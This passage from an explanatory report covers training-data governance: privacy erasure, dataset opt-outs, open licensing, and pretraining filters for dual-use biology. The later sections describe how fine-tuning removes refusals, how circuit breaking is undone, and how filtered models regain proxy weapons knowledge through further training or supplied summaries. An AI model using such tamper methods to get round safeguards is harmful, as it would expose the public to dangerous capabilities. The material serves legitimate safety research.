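If both were 80%, the model would miss one in five of the people whose names the board had hidden. The researchers then added single sentences to unrelated biographies to see what the model had learned. It was more likely to recommend a pseudonym if the person had sought asylum or survived torture, and less likely if the person had committed a crime. US regulations on disclosure make a similar distinction.

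They also showed that a filter's rules may not suit a new setting. A tool built for medical records flagged something in virtually every disability decision they tried, usually a date or the name of a hospital. One of the two agencies they studied named doctors in about 26% of its decisions, and the other in 0.36%. The researchers attributed the difference to fraud by doctors, which is more common in the first agency's programme and gives the public a reason to know the doctors' names. A tool that removed every doctor's name would treat both agencies' decisions the same way.

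The proposal is promising for legal text but would be hard to extend to CommonPool. A judge who grants a pseudonym may have heard arguments from the person concerned, while a résumé on an image-hosting site comes with no record of such arguments. The researchers also did not use their model to filter a training dataset. For now, the rules that nearly all courts share, such as hiding birth dates and minors' names, would go further than many developers' filters. The researchers suggested removal requests as a stopgap for personal data those rules don't cover.

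### One erasure request, from website to model

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data even if it is already public. A person can ask a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use her data, to erase it. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), she needs one of six grounds, such as that the controller no longer needs the data or used it unlawfully. The right also has exceptions, including one for research that erasure would seriously impair.

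Suppose a woman in Lyon posted a résumé with her address and a mention of her disability on a careers site in 2016. The résumé is now in CommonPool, and she wants it removed.

She can first ask the careers site to delete the picture. Since CommonPool holds only links, people who download the dataset later will get an error instead of her résumé. When someone found their medical records through LAION-5B, a LAION researcher replied that the website was responsible because the dataset's makers "are not hosting any of these images". That answer is reasonable if there is only one copy, but 20 of the 168 résumés in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* appeared on more than one image-hosting site. The caption, which may include her name, also stays in the table after the picture is deleted.

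Common Crawl can leave the page out of future crawls, but it does not edit the files it has already published, as its dispute with publishers showed. The picture's address and caption would remain in those files for anyone building another dataset.

CommonPool's makers could easily delete her entry if they could find it. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, says in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that an organisation may state that it cannot identify the people in its dataset, but she can then supply a web address, a username or the picture itself to help. Her disability strengthens her case, because the GDPR gives health information special protection. Under the EDPB draft, a developer should delete such data on request if she gives a plausible indication that it belongs in a protected category.

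Whether the makers must comply is less certain. The auditors thought the GDPR might cover a US research team if scraping counts as monitoring people in Europe, but they called enforcement at this stage "murky". The makers might also invoke the research exception, though deleting one résumé from 12.8 billion entries would hardly impair research. The EDPB draft does not settle the matter because it does not address organisations that collect data only to supply it to others. This gap is unfortunate because a deletion by the maintainer would protect her from everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards.

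Her data is harder to remove from copies that have already been downloaded. The EDPB draft treats the organisation that scraped the data and the developer that trains on it as separately responsible, so she may have to write to every developer, and few disclose what they trained on. The GDPR requires an organisation that erases data to notify everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. To make notification practical, CNIL recommends logging downloads and including in the dataset's licence a duty to pass on deletions. CommonPool's standard open licence contains no such duty. A developer who acts on her request may still hold the résumé in a back-up, and the EDPB found that organisations in many sectors had trouble deleting data from back-ups.

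Her rights extend to the last step, a trained model, only if someone could extract her personal data from it, which is possible with some image generators. The auditors cite experiments in which researchers gave Stable Diffusion captions from its training data and got back pictures almost identical to the training images. But developers generally cannot trace what a model has retained about one person. CNIL says that a language model's developer may ask her for prompts that make the model output her data, which leaves much of the work of finding it to her.

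If she succeeds, the developer could retrain the model without her résumé. CNIL accepts that the cost of retraining may be disproportionate, and weighs it against the sensitivity of the data and the harm disclosure could do. PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR* explains that developers can collect requests and retrain periodically, then require users to switch to the new version. If even that would cost too much, they must filter the model's output, preferably with general rules against revealing personal data rather than a blacklist of people who complained. A filter on a company's own service would not protect her from someone running a downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

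The EDPB also concedes in its draft that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. In *Regulating the Irreversible* (Privacy World, 2026), lawyers welcomed this admission but complained that the EDPB does not always adjust its demands to match. The EDPB suggests letting people object before anyone collects their data, and CNIL encourages the same. Some code datasets already offer programmers a similar opt-out. Such an option would have come too late for most people in CommonPool. The auditors could trace when 70 of the 168 résumés were first archived online. Most of those were archived before 2022, at a time when few job applicants had reason to think about AI training.

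## ROOTS, The Stack and the Common Pile: datasets with rules for consent and removal

By the time people ask to be removed from CommonPool, others have already downloaded it. A few projects have tried to settle consent and removal earlier, while building their datasets. BigScience, which had the most ambitious plan, built a 1.6-terabyte corpus called ROOTS to train its open language model, BLOOM.

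### BigScience's plan for a network of hosts

In *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022) proposed that a network of organisations look after a shared training corpus, instead of one group publishing a file for anyone to download.

Suppose a radio station in Dakar has transcripts of its programmes in Wolof. In the plan's terms, the station is both a rights holder and a data provider, since it owns the text and brings it into the network. It signs an agreement with a data host, which stores the transcripts and might promise to allow only research. A developer who wants to train a model on them then signs a second agreement with the host. That agreement has to include the station's conditions and any the host adds, so the station doesn't need to negotiate with every developer.

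Suppose a woman who phoned in to a programme finds her name and illness in a transcript. If she never gave explicit consent for the host to have this information, the host must remove it when she asks. The developer's contract extends the removal to other copies, because it forbids sharing the data and can require the developer to download a new version after a fixed period. She would make one request instead of one per developer, but a model already trained on the transcript would not change.

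The researchers wanted hosts in many countries, so that the woman and the host would probably share a legal system and similar ideas about privacy. A central Data Stewardship Organization would bring together representatives of all these groups, advised by lawyers and advocacy groups. It would also offer a standard licence to providers that couldn't afford to write their own. But removals make experiments harder to repeat, because a researcher who fetches the corpus a year later gets a different version.

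### What BigScience put into practice

*BLOOM* (2022), the report on the finished model, acknowledges that BigScience did not have time to set up the international organisation before training began. BigScience did ask some providers, including the newspaper Le Monde, for explicit permission. It also kept the 498 component datasets separate until late in the processing so it could treat each according to its source. It released 223 of the datasets after considering licences, privacy risks and agreements with providers. Researchers have to apply for access to the rest.

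People who knew the languages made many of the choices about what went into ROOTS. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) reports that 62% of the text came from sources that participants had selected and documented, often at events with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. Any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they committed to choosing its sources. Fluent speakers also set the filter thresholds for each language. The filters were meant to remove only text not "written by humans for humans", such as spam. BigScience left judgements about content to the people choosing sources, because it considered them more accountable than a filter. C4's makers, by contrast, had applied one word list to all its text.

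The other 38% came from OSCAR, a processed version of Common Crawl, and BigScience had no agreements with the owners of those pages. Despite careful planning, a software bug also meant that all the code BigScience took from GitHub, the main website for sharing code, was under the GPL. This "copyleft" licence requires anyone who shares a modified version to use the same terms, and its supporters have been especially vocal in objecting to AI training.

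*The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) describes a search engine that BigScience's researchers later built for the whole corpus. The engine shows passages of up to 128 words with most personal details hidden, and anyone can flag a passage that violates their privacy or copyright. But the governance structure had operated only while the project lasted, so someone who flagged their own medical details in 2023 had no assurance that anyone would delete them. Piktus and colleagues wrote that the flags would mainly serve future research, and could support removals if a later project relied on the same hosts and agreements.

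### Opting out of The Stack

BigCode, a project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, took a simpler approach with The Stack, a dataset of computer code released in October 2022. It downloaded 137 million public repositories (folders that hold a project's files) from GitHub and kept only code under permissive licences, which let anyone reuse it with few conditions (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022, *The Stack*). This reduced the data for the 30 programming languages in the first version from 29 terabytes to 3.1.

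Many developers had chosen those licences before anyone trained language models on code, so BigCode also let them opt out. Hughes, de Vries and colleagues (2023), in *The BigCode Project Governance Card*, explain the procedure as it stood after BigCode simplified it:

1. A developer enters her GitHub username in a search tool called "Am I in The Stack", which lists any of her repositories that the dataset contains.
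2. The tool gives her a link for sending a removal request through GitHub. If she is already logged in, this takes two clicks.
3. Software checks that the account sending the request owns the repositories. At first, she had to fill in a form and wait for someone to check this by hand.
4. BigCode leaves the repositories out of the next version, and keeps a record of the request so that later versions leave them out too.

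Few people have used the removal process. *SantaCoder* (2023), the report on BigCode's first model, records nine requests before the first cut-off, covering 299 repositories. BigCode had already excluded more than half of these repositories because they had no permissive licence. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) gives the figures for a larger successor dataset.

| Version | People or organisations opting out | Repositories removed |
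|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (December 2022) | 9 | 138 |
| 1.2 (March 2023) | 44 | – |
| 2 (2024) | 91 | 1,561 |

Only a repository's owner can opt out, so people who contribute to someone else's repository cannot withdraw their own work. In July 2026, a contributor to NixOS, a free operating system, asked the organisation to withdraw all its repositories for this reason. In the forum thread, *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, others replied that he had contributed under a licence that lets anyone use the code for any purpose. One hoped that training on the code would make models better at helping NixOS users. The contributor answered that the licence also requires users to preserve the copyright notice, which he thought AI developers would not do. A participant promised to put the matter on the steering committee's agenda.

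Voting seems a reasonable way to decide whether to remove jointly written code, but a contributor who loses the vote still has their code in the dataset. Letting each contributor remove their own lines would also have problems, since the remaining code might no longer make sense. Kocetkov and colleagues hoped to eventually allow removal requests for individual files.

Opting out also leaves copies in other people's repositories. Permissive licences allow such copying, and Kocetkov and colleagues found that 38.6% of the permissively licensed files were near-duplicates of other files. They accepted a file if at least one repository containing it had a permissive licence, so the dataset could include code that someone had copied into such a repository without permission.

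### The duty to use the newest version

Removing a developer's code from a dataset protects them only if people stop using older versions. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack* therefore requires users to agree, before downloading, to update their copies to the "most recent usable version" that the maintainers specify and to impose the same terms on anyone they share the dataset with. These terms resemble the contracts in BigScience's plan, and Yacine Jernite worked on both projects.

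There is little sign that anyone enforces these terms. Users have to provide an email address so the maintainers can tell them about new versions, but neither the terms nor the Governance Card describes any check on whether users update, or any penalty if they don't. By May 2023, users had downloaded the dataset 50,200 times.

It is also unclear whether the duty applies to trained models. In *Queries for the latest usable version*, a thread on the dataset's discussion page, a user named kiyono asked whether developers had to retrain their models whenever a new version came out. No one has replied. The terms mention only copies of the dataset, so developers probably don't have to retrain.

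The maintainers themselves have been slow to release new versions. They planned one every three months, and promised to stop distributing the dataset in its current form if they could no longer maintain it. Version 1.2 covered requests made by 9 February 2023, and version 1.3, according to Hugging Face, covers those made before 29 July 2026. Someone who opted out of version 1 in spring 2023 waited more than three years, and in that time even users who followed the terms still had her code.

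Derivative datasets add further delay. BigCode made StarCoderData from The Stack to train its StarCoder models. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a much later model, lists StarCoderData among its training data and gives the same February 2023 cut-off for opt-outs. The terms can also be misreported. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a dataset with 26.6 billion tokens from The Stack and names OpenRAIL-M as the governing licence, but BigCode wrote that licence for its models, and The Stack has its own terms. A developer who relied on this description might never learn of the duty to update.

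Hugging Face released The Stack v3 in July 2026 and seems to have dropped the duty to install updates. The maintainers promise in the documentation to remove opted-out repositories before each patch release, but the documentation doesn't require anyone to install the patch. A user has since uploaded a separate copy to Hugging Face, and the maintainers' patches would not automatically change that copy.

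### Restricting access to labelled secrets

BigCode applied much stricter controls to a small dataset that it built to find personal information in code. Programmers often leave names, email addresses, passwords and access keys for online services in their files. BigCode paid crowd workers $39,000 to mark such details in 12,000 samples from The Stack. It then trained a detector on the marked samples and used it to redact personal information from StarCoderData. The detector reached an F1 score of 90%.

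The labelled samples would be useful to other researchers, but also to thieves, since the labels show where the passwords and keys are. Researchers therefore have to apply for access, and the maintainers decide case by case. Anyone they approve must accept terms of use. When a developer opts out of The Stack, BigCode also removes her code from this dataset.

The same secrets were still in The Stack itself, which anyone could download after accepting the terms, so the restriction made them harder to find but did not keep them private. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* offers a redacted version for training, but also the full, unredacted corpus from 224 million repositories. It warns that the files may contain credentials, which users are responsible for removing. That is a lot to ask of users, given how much work BigCode put into its own detector.

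### The Pile and its openly licensed successor

In 2020 EleutherAI released the Pile, a large text dataset that many developers used and researchers treated as a standard for comparing models. It included Books3, a collection of pirated books. Rights holders objected, and the Pile went offline, as Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* (2025) recounts.

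EleutherAI argued in its announcement of *The Common Pile v0.1* that outsiders cannot properly study memorisation, privacy or bias without access to training data. It also thought lawsuits had made AI companies more secretive without meaningfully changing where they got their text. A dataset that EleutherAI could lawfully share would avoid that problem.

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources for *The Common Pile v0.1*. They meant to include only text in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. They excluded text under licences that forbid commercial use or modified versions.

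Much of the work went into checking whether the licences were genuine. People often republish someone else's work under a licence they have no right to give, which the researchers call "license laundering". On YouTube, they found entire episodes of the cartoon *Sailor Moon* marked as free to reuse. So they hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that publish their own material and transcribed 1.1 million videos from them. For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for open licences, then manually checked the 1,000 largest sites.

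Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, says in her talk *Building Public Data for LLMs* that the checks became much more reliable when reviewers stopped asking "Can we use this?" and instead looked for a reason to reject each source. This left them with less data. The work took more than 20 researchers over two years, and Kandpal and colleagues still expect some mislabelled text got through.

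Two models with 7 billion parameters, trained on the Common Pile, performed about as well as Llama 1 and 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing. But those Llama models were already old by 2025. Qwen 3, a newer model included for reference, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as the larger of the two Common Pile training runs. In smaller tests, models trained on the Common Pile did worse than those trained on FineWeb. EleutherAI attributes this to FineWeb's larger starting pool, which lets its makers be choosier.

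An open licence gives the copyright holder's permission, though Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose these licences did not necessarily have AI training in mind. The licence does not show whether a text is harmful. Biderman worries about the dataset's old books, many of which portray women, Muslims and people of colour in ways a model should not learn to imitate.

### Harvard's tighter control

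In June 2025, the same month as the Common Pile, Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative released Institutional Books, a dataset of almost a million public domain books from the university's library. Anyone may copy a public domain book, but Harvard requires users of the dataset to give their contact details and agree to noncommercial use. They may not redistribute the dataset or publish a derivative that could replace it.

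The books are out of copyright, so their authors' consent is not at issue. Harvard wanted to know who was using the collection and involve them in deciding how to manage it. Its researchers wrote that "minor friction" could help build a community. Open Future adds that the restrictions give Harvard bargaining power if a large AI company wants the books, and perhaps a way to get help with the costs.

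Biderman disagrees. By her standard, Institutional Books is not open, because the licence on the collection restricts how people may use it even though every book inside is free. Her objection is strong for small companies that want to build a product, since Harvard's terms exclude them as well as large ones. But Harvard's model has an advantage for removals. If someone finds a problem in the dataset, Harvard knows whom to contact, and nobody else is supposed to distribute copies. EleutherAI can correct its own version of the Common Pile, but anyone may keep sharing the old one.

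### Two sets of principles

Open Future, a European think tank, had already argued for managing datasets as commons. Open Future's *Commons-based Data Set Governance for AI* (2024) proposes six principles:

1. Share as much as possible while keeping necessary restrictions.
2. Document the data and where it came from.
3. Respect the choices of the people who created the data or appear in it.
4. Protect the commons, for example by ensuring fair pay and returning some of the value to it.
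5. Maintain quality, which includes checking for bias and separating human writing from synthetic text.
6. Give the work to trusted institutions and involve the community in decisions.

These principles can conflict. Harvard's ban on commercial use may protect the commons, but it also reduces sharing. Open Future leaves maintainers to weigh one against the other, which is probably right for a general guide but gives little help to a maintainer facing a particular removal request.

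In June 2024, EleutherAI and Mozilla brought together 30 people from AI startups, nonprofit laboratories and civil society groups to examine three openly licensed datasets, including the then unfinished Common Pile. The participants agreed on seven principles, starting with support for competition among developers of language models. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) presents the results as a shared reference for others building such datasets. Licensing remains hard to get right. For example, the Common Pile's makers left out YouTube-Commons, another of the three datasets, because they could not trust its licence information.

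Both sets of principles are voluntary. A maintainer can adopt them and still fall years behind on removals.

### Who opt-outs reach

Critics object that opt-outs put the burden on the people affected and reach few of them. The Stack's numbers seem to support this. BigCode downloaded about 17.6 million repositories with one of the three most common permissive licences, and 138 repositories were removed from version 1.1, or roughly one for every 128,000.

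But a low number of requests could also mean that few people object. In early 2023, BigCode held interviews and workshops with 50 people, mostly from North America and Europe. Most felt neutral or positive about the use of their permissively licensed code, and none of those interviewed wanted to opt out. They valued being able to check whether their code was included and choose whether it should be. However, BigCode found them through open-data events and a research community that already favours sharing, so they were probably more sympathetic to this use than the average programmer.

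The number of requests can't settle the question, because it depends on awareness as much as on opinion:

share opting out = share who object × share of objectors who know × share of those who act

Suppose 5% of developers object, 2% of those know about the dataset, and half of those send a request. Then only 0.05% of developers opt out.

Awareness of the opt-out was certainly low at first, because hardly anyone had time to find out about it before the first cut-off. *SantaCoder* gives that date as 31 October 2022, four days after The Stack's release, while the dataset card gives 15 November, the day BigCode announced its search tool. Developers who opted out often had reasons others might share. Some thought it unfair to use their code without payment, some had left personal information in it, and some wanted BigCode to ask first.

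A developer who objects to AI training in general also has to find each opt-out separately. A request to be removed from The Stack doesn't apply to Common Crawl, which has its own procedure. heise online's *Only with opt-out* reported that in April 2026 GitHub began training on people's interactions with its Copilot assistant unless they opted out through another setting.

Still, two clicks is about as easy as opting out can get. An opt-out also helps someone with a specific problem, such as a password in an old file. But it is a poor substitute for permission from people who have never heard of the dataset.

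For those people, the default matters far more. The licence rule kept about 90% of the code out of The Stack's first version without the code's authors having to do anything. BigCode excluded the 82% of repositories for which it found no licence. Under ordinary copyright rules, publishing code without a licence does not give others permission to copy it.

The Stack v2 included some code without a licence, which EleutherAI had to remove before using the dataset in the Common Pile. The Stack v3 also includes such code, so developers who never gave permission now have to find the dataset and opt out if they want their code removed.

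## Deep Ignorance: removing dual-use biology from a text corpus

Licences and opt-outs keep out text whose owners object or never gave permission, but they do little about dual-use biology, since the people who write it are unlikely to object. A maintainer who doesn't want models to learn it has to find and delete the text. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested how well this works, and published the results as *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026). They trained language models from scratch on web text from DCLM, with and without the documents their filter flagged, and compared what the models knew.

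"Deep Ignorance" focuses mainly on open-weight models. Developers usually teach a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads the model can train it further, and a few hundred steps are typically enough to undo the refusals. (A step is one adjustment of the model's parameters after it processes a small batch of text.) The researchers reasoned that if a model had never learned the dangerous material, there would be much less to recover.

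### The two-stage filter

To recognise hazardous papers, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of test questions with an accompanying collection of scientific papers. Subject experts had compiled it to cover laboratory techniques and biological processes that are harmless in themselves but related to what someone would need to know to make a biological weapon. Using this proxy for dangerous knowledge let the researchers publish their data and results fairly freely.

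The full filter works in three steps:

1. Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, extracted key terms from 24,453 of the papers. This produced a blocklist of about 6,000 terms.
2. A program searched every document in the corpus for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the web text, stayed in without further checks.
3. A small classifier scored the other documents, and the filter removed those above a threshold. The researchers had trained the classifier on about 198,000 examples of proxy papers, ordinary biology papers and general text.

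A health leaflet on how coughing spreads pathogens might contain two listed terms, for example, but the classifier should keep it.

Requiring two matches makes the blocklist gentler than C4's, which deleted a page for a single word. If each word of a harmless text has a probability *p* of being on the list, a text of *n* words survives a two-match rule with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

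At the invented rate from the C4 example, one word in 10,000, a 10,000-word article now has a 74% chance of surviving instead of 37%. A 50,000-word book still has only a 4% chance, which is one reason to have a classifier check the matches.

The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, or roughly 2,900 processor-hours. The blocklist needs only ordinary processors and clears most documents, so the classifier has to process fewer than one in ten. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computing as training one of the models.

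The researchers used the classifier for only some of the filtering. They trained each model in two phases, first on 500 billion tokens from a deduplicated copy of DCLM and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text with more science in it. Their "strong filter" used only the blocklist in both phases and deleted every document with two or more matches. This removed 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the first phase, or about 34.5 million, and 9.36% of those in the second. Their "weak filter" was the same in the first phase but added the classifier in the second, where it removed only 4.96% of documents.

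The classifier therefore cleared nearly half of the second-phase documents that the blocklist had flagged. If it was right about them, nearly half of the strong filter's removals in that phase were false positives. The researchers had chosen to remove too much rather than too little. In the weakly filtered data, they replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science about the same. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones trained on a little of their text twice.

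### Effects on hazardous and general knowledge

WMDP-Bio has about 1,270 multiple-choice questions with four answers each. Deep Ignorance dropped 405 of them because three different models could answer them correctly from the choices alone. It also tested models in a second format, in which a model rates each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing scores 25% in both formats.

The scores come from the model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. MMLU is a widely used exam covering dozens of subjects, and the last column averages it with three tests of common sense and reading. The table also includes a strengthened version of circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after training to disrupt a model's internal activity when it starts to process a forbidden subject.

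| Model | Proxy questions, choices shown | Proxy questions, choices separate | MMLU | Four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking | 27.4% | 24.4% | 42.7% | 56.4% |

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the study, describes the filtered models' scores as close to random chance, which is accurate when the models rate each answer separately. When the choices appear together, the weak filter only halves the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, from 18 points to 9.

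The strong filter wasn't clearly more effective, either. With 868 questions left in the multiple-choice test, the chance error on each score is about 1.6 points, so 35.4% and 34.0% are practically the same. Deleting the extra documents in the second phase brought little benefit that these tests could detect, and the MMLU score was lower. A maintainer copying this method would probably do better to include the classifier.

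EleutherAI was surprised by how little the general scores changed after the blocklist removed such a large share of the documents, and concluded that filtering too little was a more common problem than filtering too much. The evidence for this is good for average performance, but a general exam has few questions on any one subject, and the C4 word list showed that a filter can damage some kinds of writing much more than the average. Kyle O'Brien, one of the two lead researchers, has since written that the filter did not notably reduce scores on MMLU's biology questions, though it would take a harder test to show what a working virologist would find missing. He thinks that replacing the removed documents with general biology prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge.

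### Why facts may differ from abuse

These results seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' experiment on C4, in which a model trained on some abusive posts was easier to make polite afterwards. To investigate this, O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, some of them trained on text filtered for toxic and other harmful content. The filtered models were not consistently more resistant to further training than the unfiltered ones.

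"Deep Ignorance" speculates that a model can be abusive without any particular knowledge, because it can assemble an insult from ordinary words that occur throughout the corpus. A laboratory technique requires precise facts that only a small share of documents contain, so deleting those documents can leave a gap in the model's knowledge. If this is right, maintainers should expect deletion to work better on technical knowledge than on toxicity, even when they use the same kind of filter for both.

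### Tamper resistance

To measure tamper resistance, the researchers trained the finished models further on the proxy papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of the same training. Training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles also quickly weakened circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on the proxy questions. Deep Ignorance estimates that filtering resists tampering more than ten times as well as the best safeguards added after training.

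Deep Ignorance acknowledges that 300 million tokens isn't much in absolute terms. It is about 0.05% of what each model read in training, and someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run many thousands. EleutherAI thinks suitable text would be harder to get than computing power, since compiling the WMDP collections and tests cost over $200,000. It therefore hopes that filtering will hold back people with little data, but does not expect filtering to withstand an unlimited supply.

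Circuit breaking and filtering worked better together than either did alone. This was especially clear in a test of whether a model could use information it had never learned. The researchers took 1,000 summaries from the proxy papers and had another AI model write a question about each. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summaries, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given the relevant one. Adding circuit breaking prevented most of this improvement, but no combination of safeguards held up when the researchers both supplied the summaries and trained the models further.

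The test gave the model exactly the right summary, as a perfect search engine would, so it probably overstates how well a real search would work. EleutherAI also suggests that this weakness could be useful, because a company that runs a filtered model on its own servers could connect it to a database of dual-use papers only for vetted scientists.

The models in these experiments were small by current standards, handled only text, and had not been trained to follow instructions. The tests were multiple-choice questions about a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge. Deep Ignorance did not test whether a filtered model would be less useful to a person trying to do something harmful in a laboratory, which is what a dataset maintainer would most want to know.

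### Anthropic's experiment and the argument over it

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month that *Deep Ignorance* first appeared. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained pairs of models with and without it. Accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the share of the model's knowledge that remained was

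(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.67

so the filter removed about a third. They found no significant loss in general knowledge, mathematics, code, prose, or ordinary chemistry and biology. They didn't test how the models responded to further training, and they described the model only as medium-sized.

Deep Ignorance also compared six kinds of classifier. The most accurate used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document and reached an F1 score of 0.96, but it was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples reached 0.94. When the researchers had the large model double-check what the small one flagged, the filter stopped working, and the resulting model showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than the unfiltered one. The researchers suspect that their test documents, which an AI model had written, were too unlike real web pages. DCLM's makers had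 similar trouble with their quality classifiers. The only reliable way to compare filters may be to train a model on the output of each, which few maintainers can afford.

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained why the company had decided filtering wasn't the right way to deal with chemical and biological weapons. He agreed that if a model knows little about a dangerous subject, it matters less whether someone tricks or steals it. But removing only information directly about weapons had fairly small effects, and removing more gave mixed results. He thought that making a model unhelpful for weapons work would probably mean deleting so much biology and chemistry that it would be much less useful to scientists.

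Wei's other objection was that models can look up what the filter removed. They increasingly use search and other tools for research, so what they learned in training matters less. Anthropic had also tried filtering what models look up, but did not think this gave enough protection. It prefers to screen a model's inputs and outputs with separate classifiers, which it can update whenever someone finds a way around them. Wei left open whether filtering might suit other subjects with few legitimate uses.

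O'Brien welcomed the account but wanted more evidence. Wei hadn't said how elaborate Anthropic's filter was, whether the company had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones on related subjects, or how it had tested the models. O'Brien also questioned whether one model had to serve everybody. A developer could train a model on filtered text for the general public, then train a copy further on the removed text for registered scientists.

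His main reply was that Anthropic can debate the trade-off only because it has other safeguards. Claude runs on computers that the company controls, so the company can screen every request. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model running on a stranger's computer, and its refusal training is easy to remove. The developer therefore has little left to control except the model's knowledge.

The two arguments are more compatible than they look. A company that already screens for dangerous information from web searches will catch the same information when it comes from the model's memory, so filtering the training data adds little. An open-weight developer has no such screen and gains more from filtering, but users can connect its model to a search engine and could retrieve information that was filtered out. O'Brien's reply shows that open-weight developers need filtering more than Anthropic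 does, but not that filtering will be enough.

O'Brien has since moved closer to Wei's position. In autumn 2026 he wrote that filtering alone was insufficient for open-weight models, and that he worried his own work had been too optimistic. In 2025 he had thought that giving a model a search tool would add little, because a person could use the same tool directly. He now thinks that was a mistake from the time of simple chatbots. Although he can program, he gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. He would like open-weight developers to invest in methods that stop a model from reasoning about a dangerous subject even when someone supplies the facts.

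### Removing words instead of documents

Wei was partly concerned that a filter strict enough to remove the harmful material would also remove too much harmless material. A finer filter might reduce this problem. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens and kept the rest of each document. If an article on hydroponic farming mentions salmonella once, a document filter has to keep or delete the whole article, while a token filter can replace a few words with a marker and let the model learn from the rest.

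They used medicine as the subject to remove, because their models were too small to show any really dangerous ability. They wanted the models to stay good at biology, its nearest neighbour. To express the effect, they asked how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to do as well on medicine

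For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. Both figures grew with model size. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

Token filtering also helped address critics' concern that a model may need to know a subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained the models to decline medical questions and answer others. Models trained with token removal declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining many ordinary ones. The document-filtered model generalised poorly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think a model can easily recognise words it has hardly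 ever trained on, whereas abusive text consists of familiar words.

A dataset maintainer would have some trouble offering this to everyone because developers split text into different tokens. Rathi and Radford had to redo their labels when they changed how they split text. The maintainer would probably have to mark passages in the original text and let developers convert the marks into their own tokens.

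### DETER and the effect of model size

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried adding a second defence during training. They removed the most medical documents, totalling 20% of tokens, from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they trained the model for one step to be worse at predicting the most medical quarter of the removed text.

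The researchers trained each model further on medical papers and measured how many millions of tokens it needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

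At the largest size, DETER required about 20 times as much text as document filtering alone. It also damaged biology knowledge somewhat more, but had little effect on general knowledge. Its advantage over document filtering grew with model size, but Glarou and Jaggi stress that the amounts are small. Every model eventually caught up, and 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the largest model was trained on.

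The figures for document filtering are much less encouraging here than in *Deep Ignorance*. Filtered models caught up after 100,000 tokens of further training, whereas those in *Deep Ignorance* were still behind after 300 million. The studies differ in subject and model, but much of the gap probably arises because this one measured how well models predict text, while *Deep Ignorance* tested them with exam questions. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, long before it has learned enough facts to pass an exam. Rathi and Radford, who also measured prediction, found that document filtering resisted further training only 1.5 times as well as a leading method of removing knowledge after training, compared with 13 times for token removal. A claim that filtering is tamper-resistant is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how resistance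 was tested.

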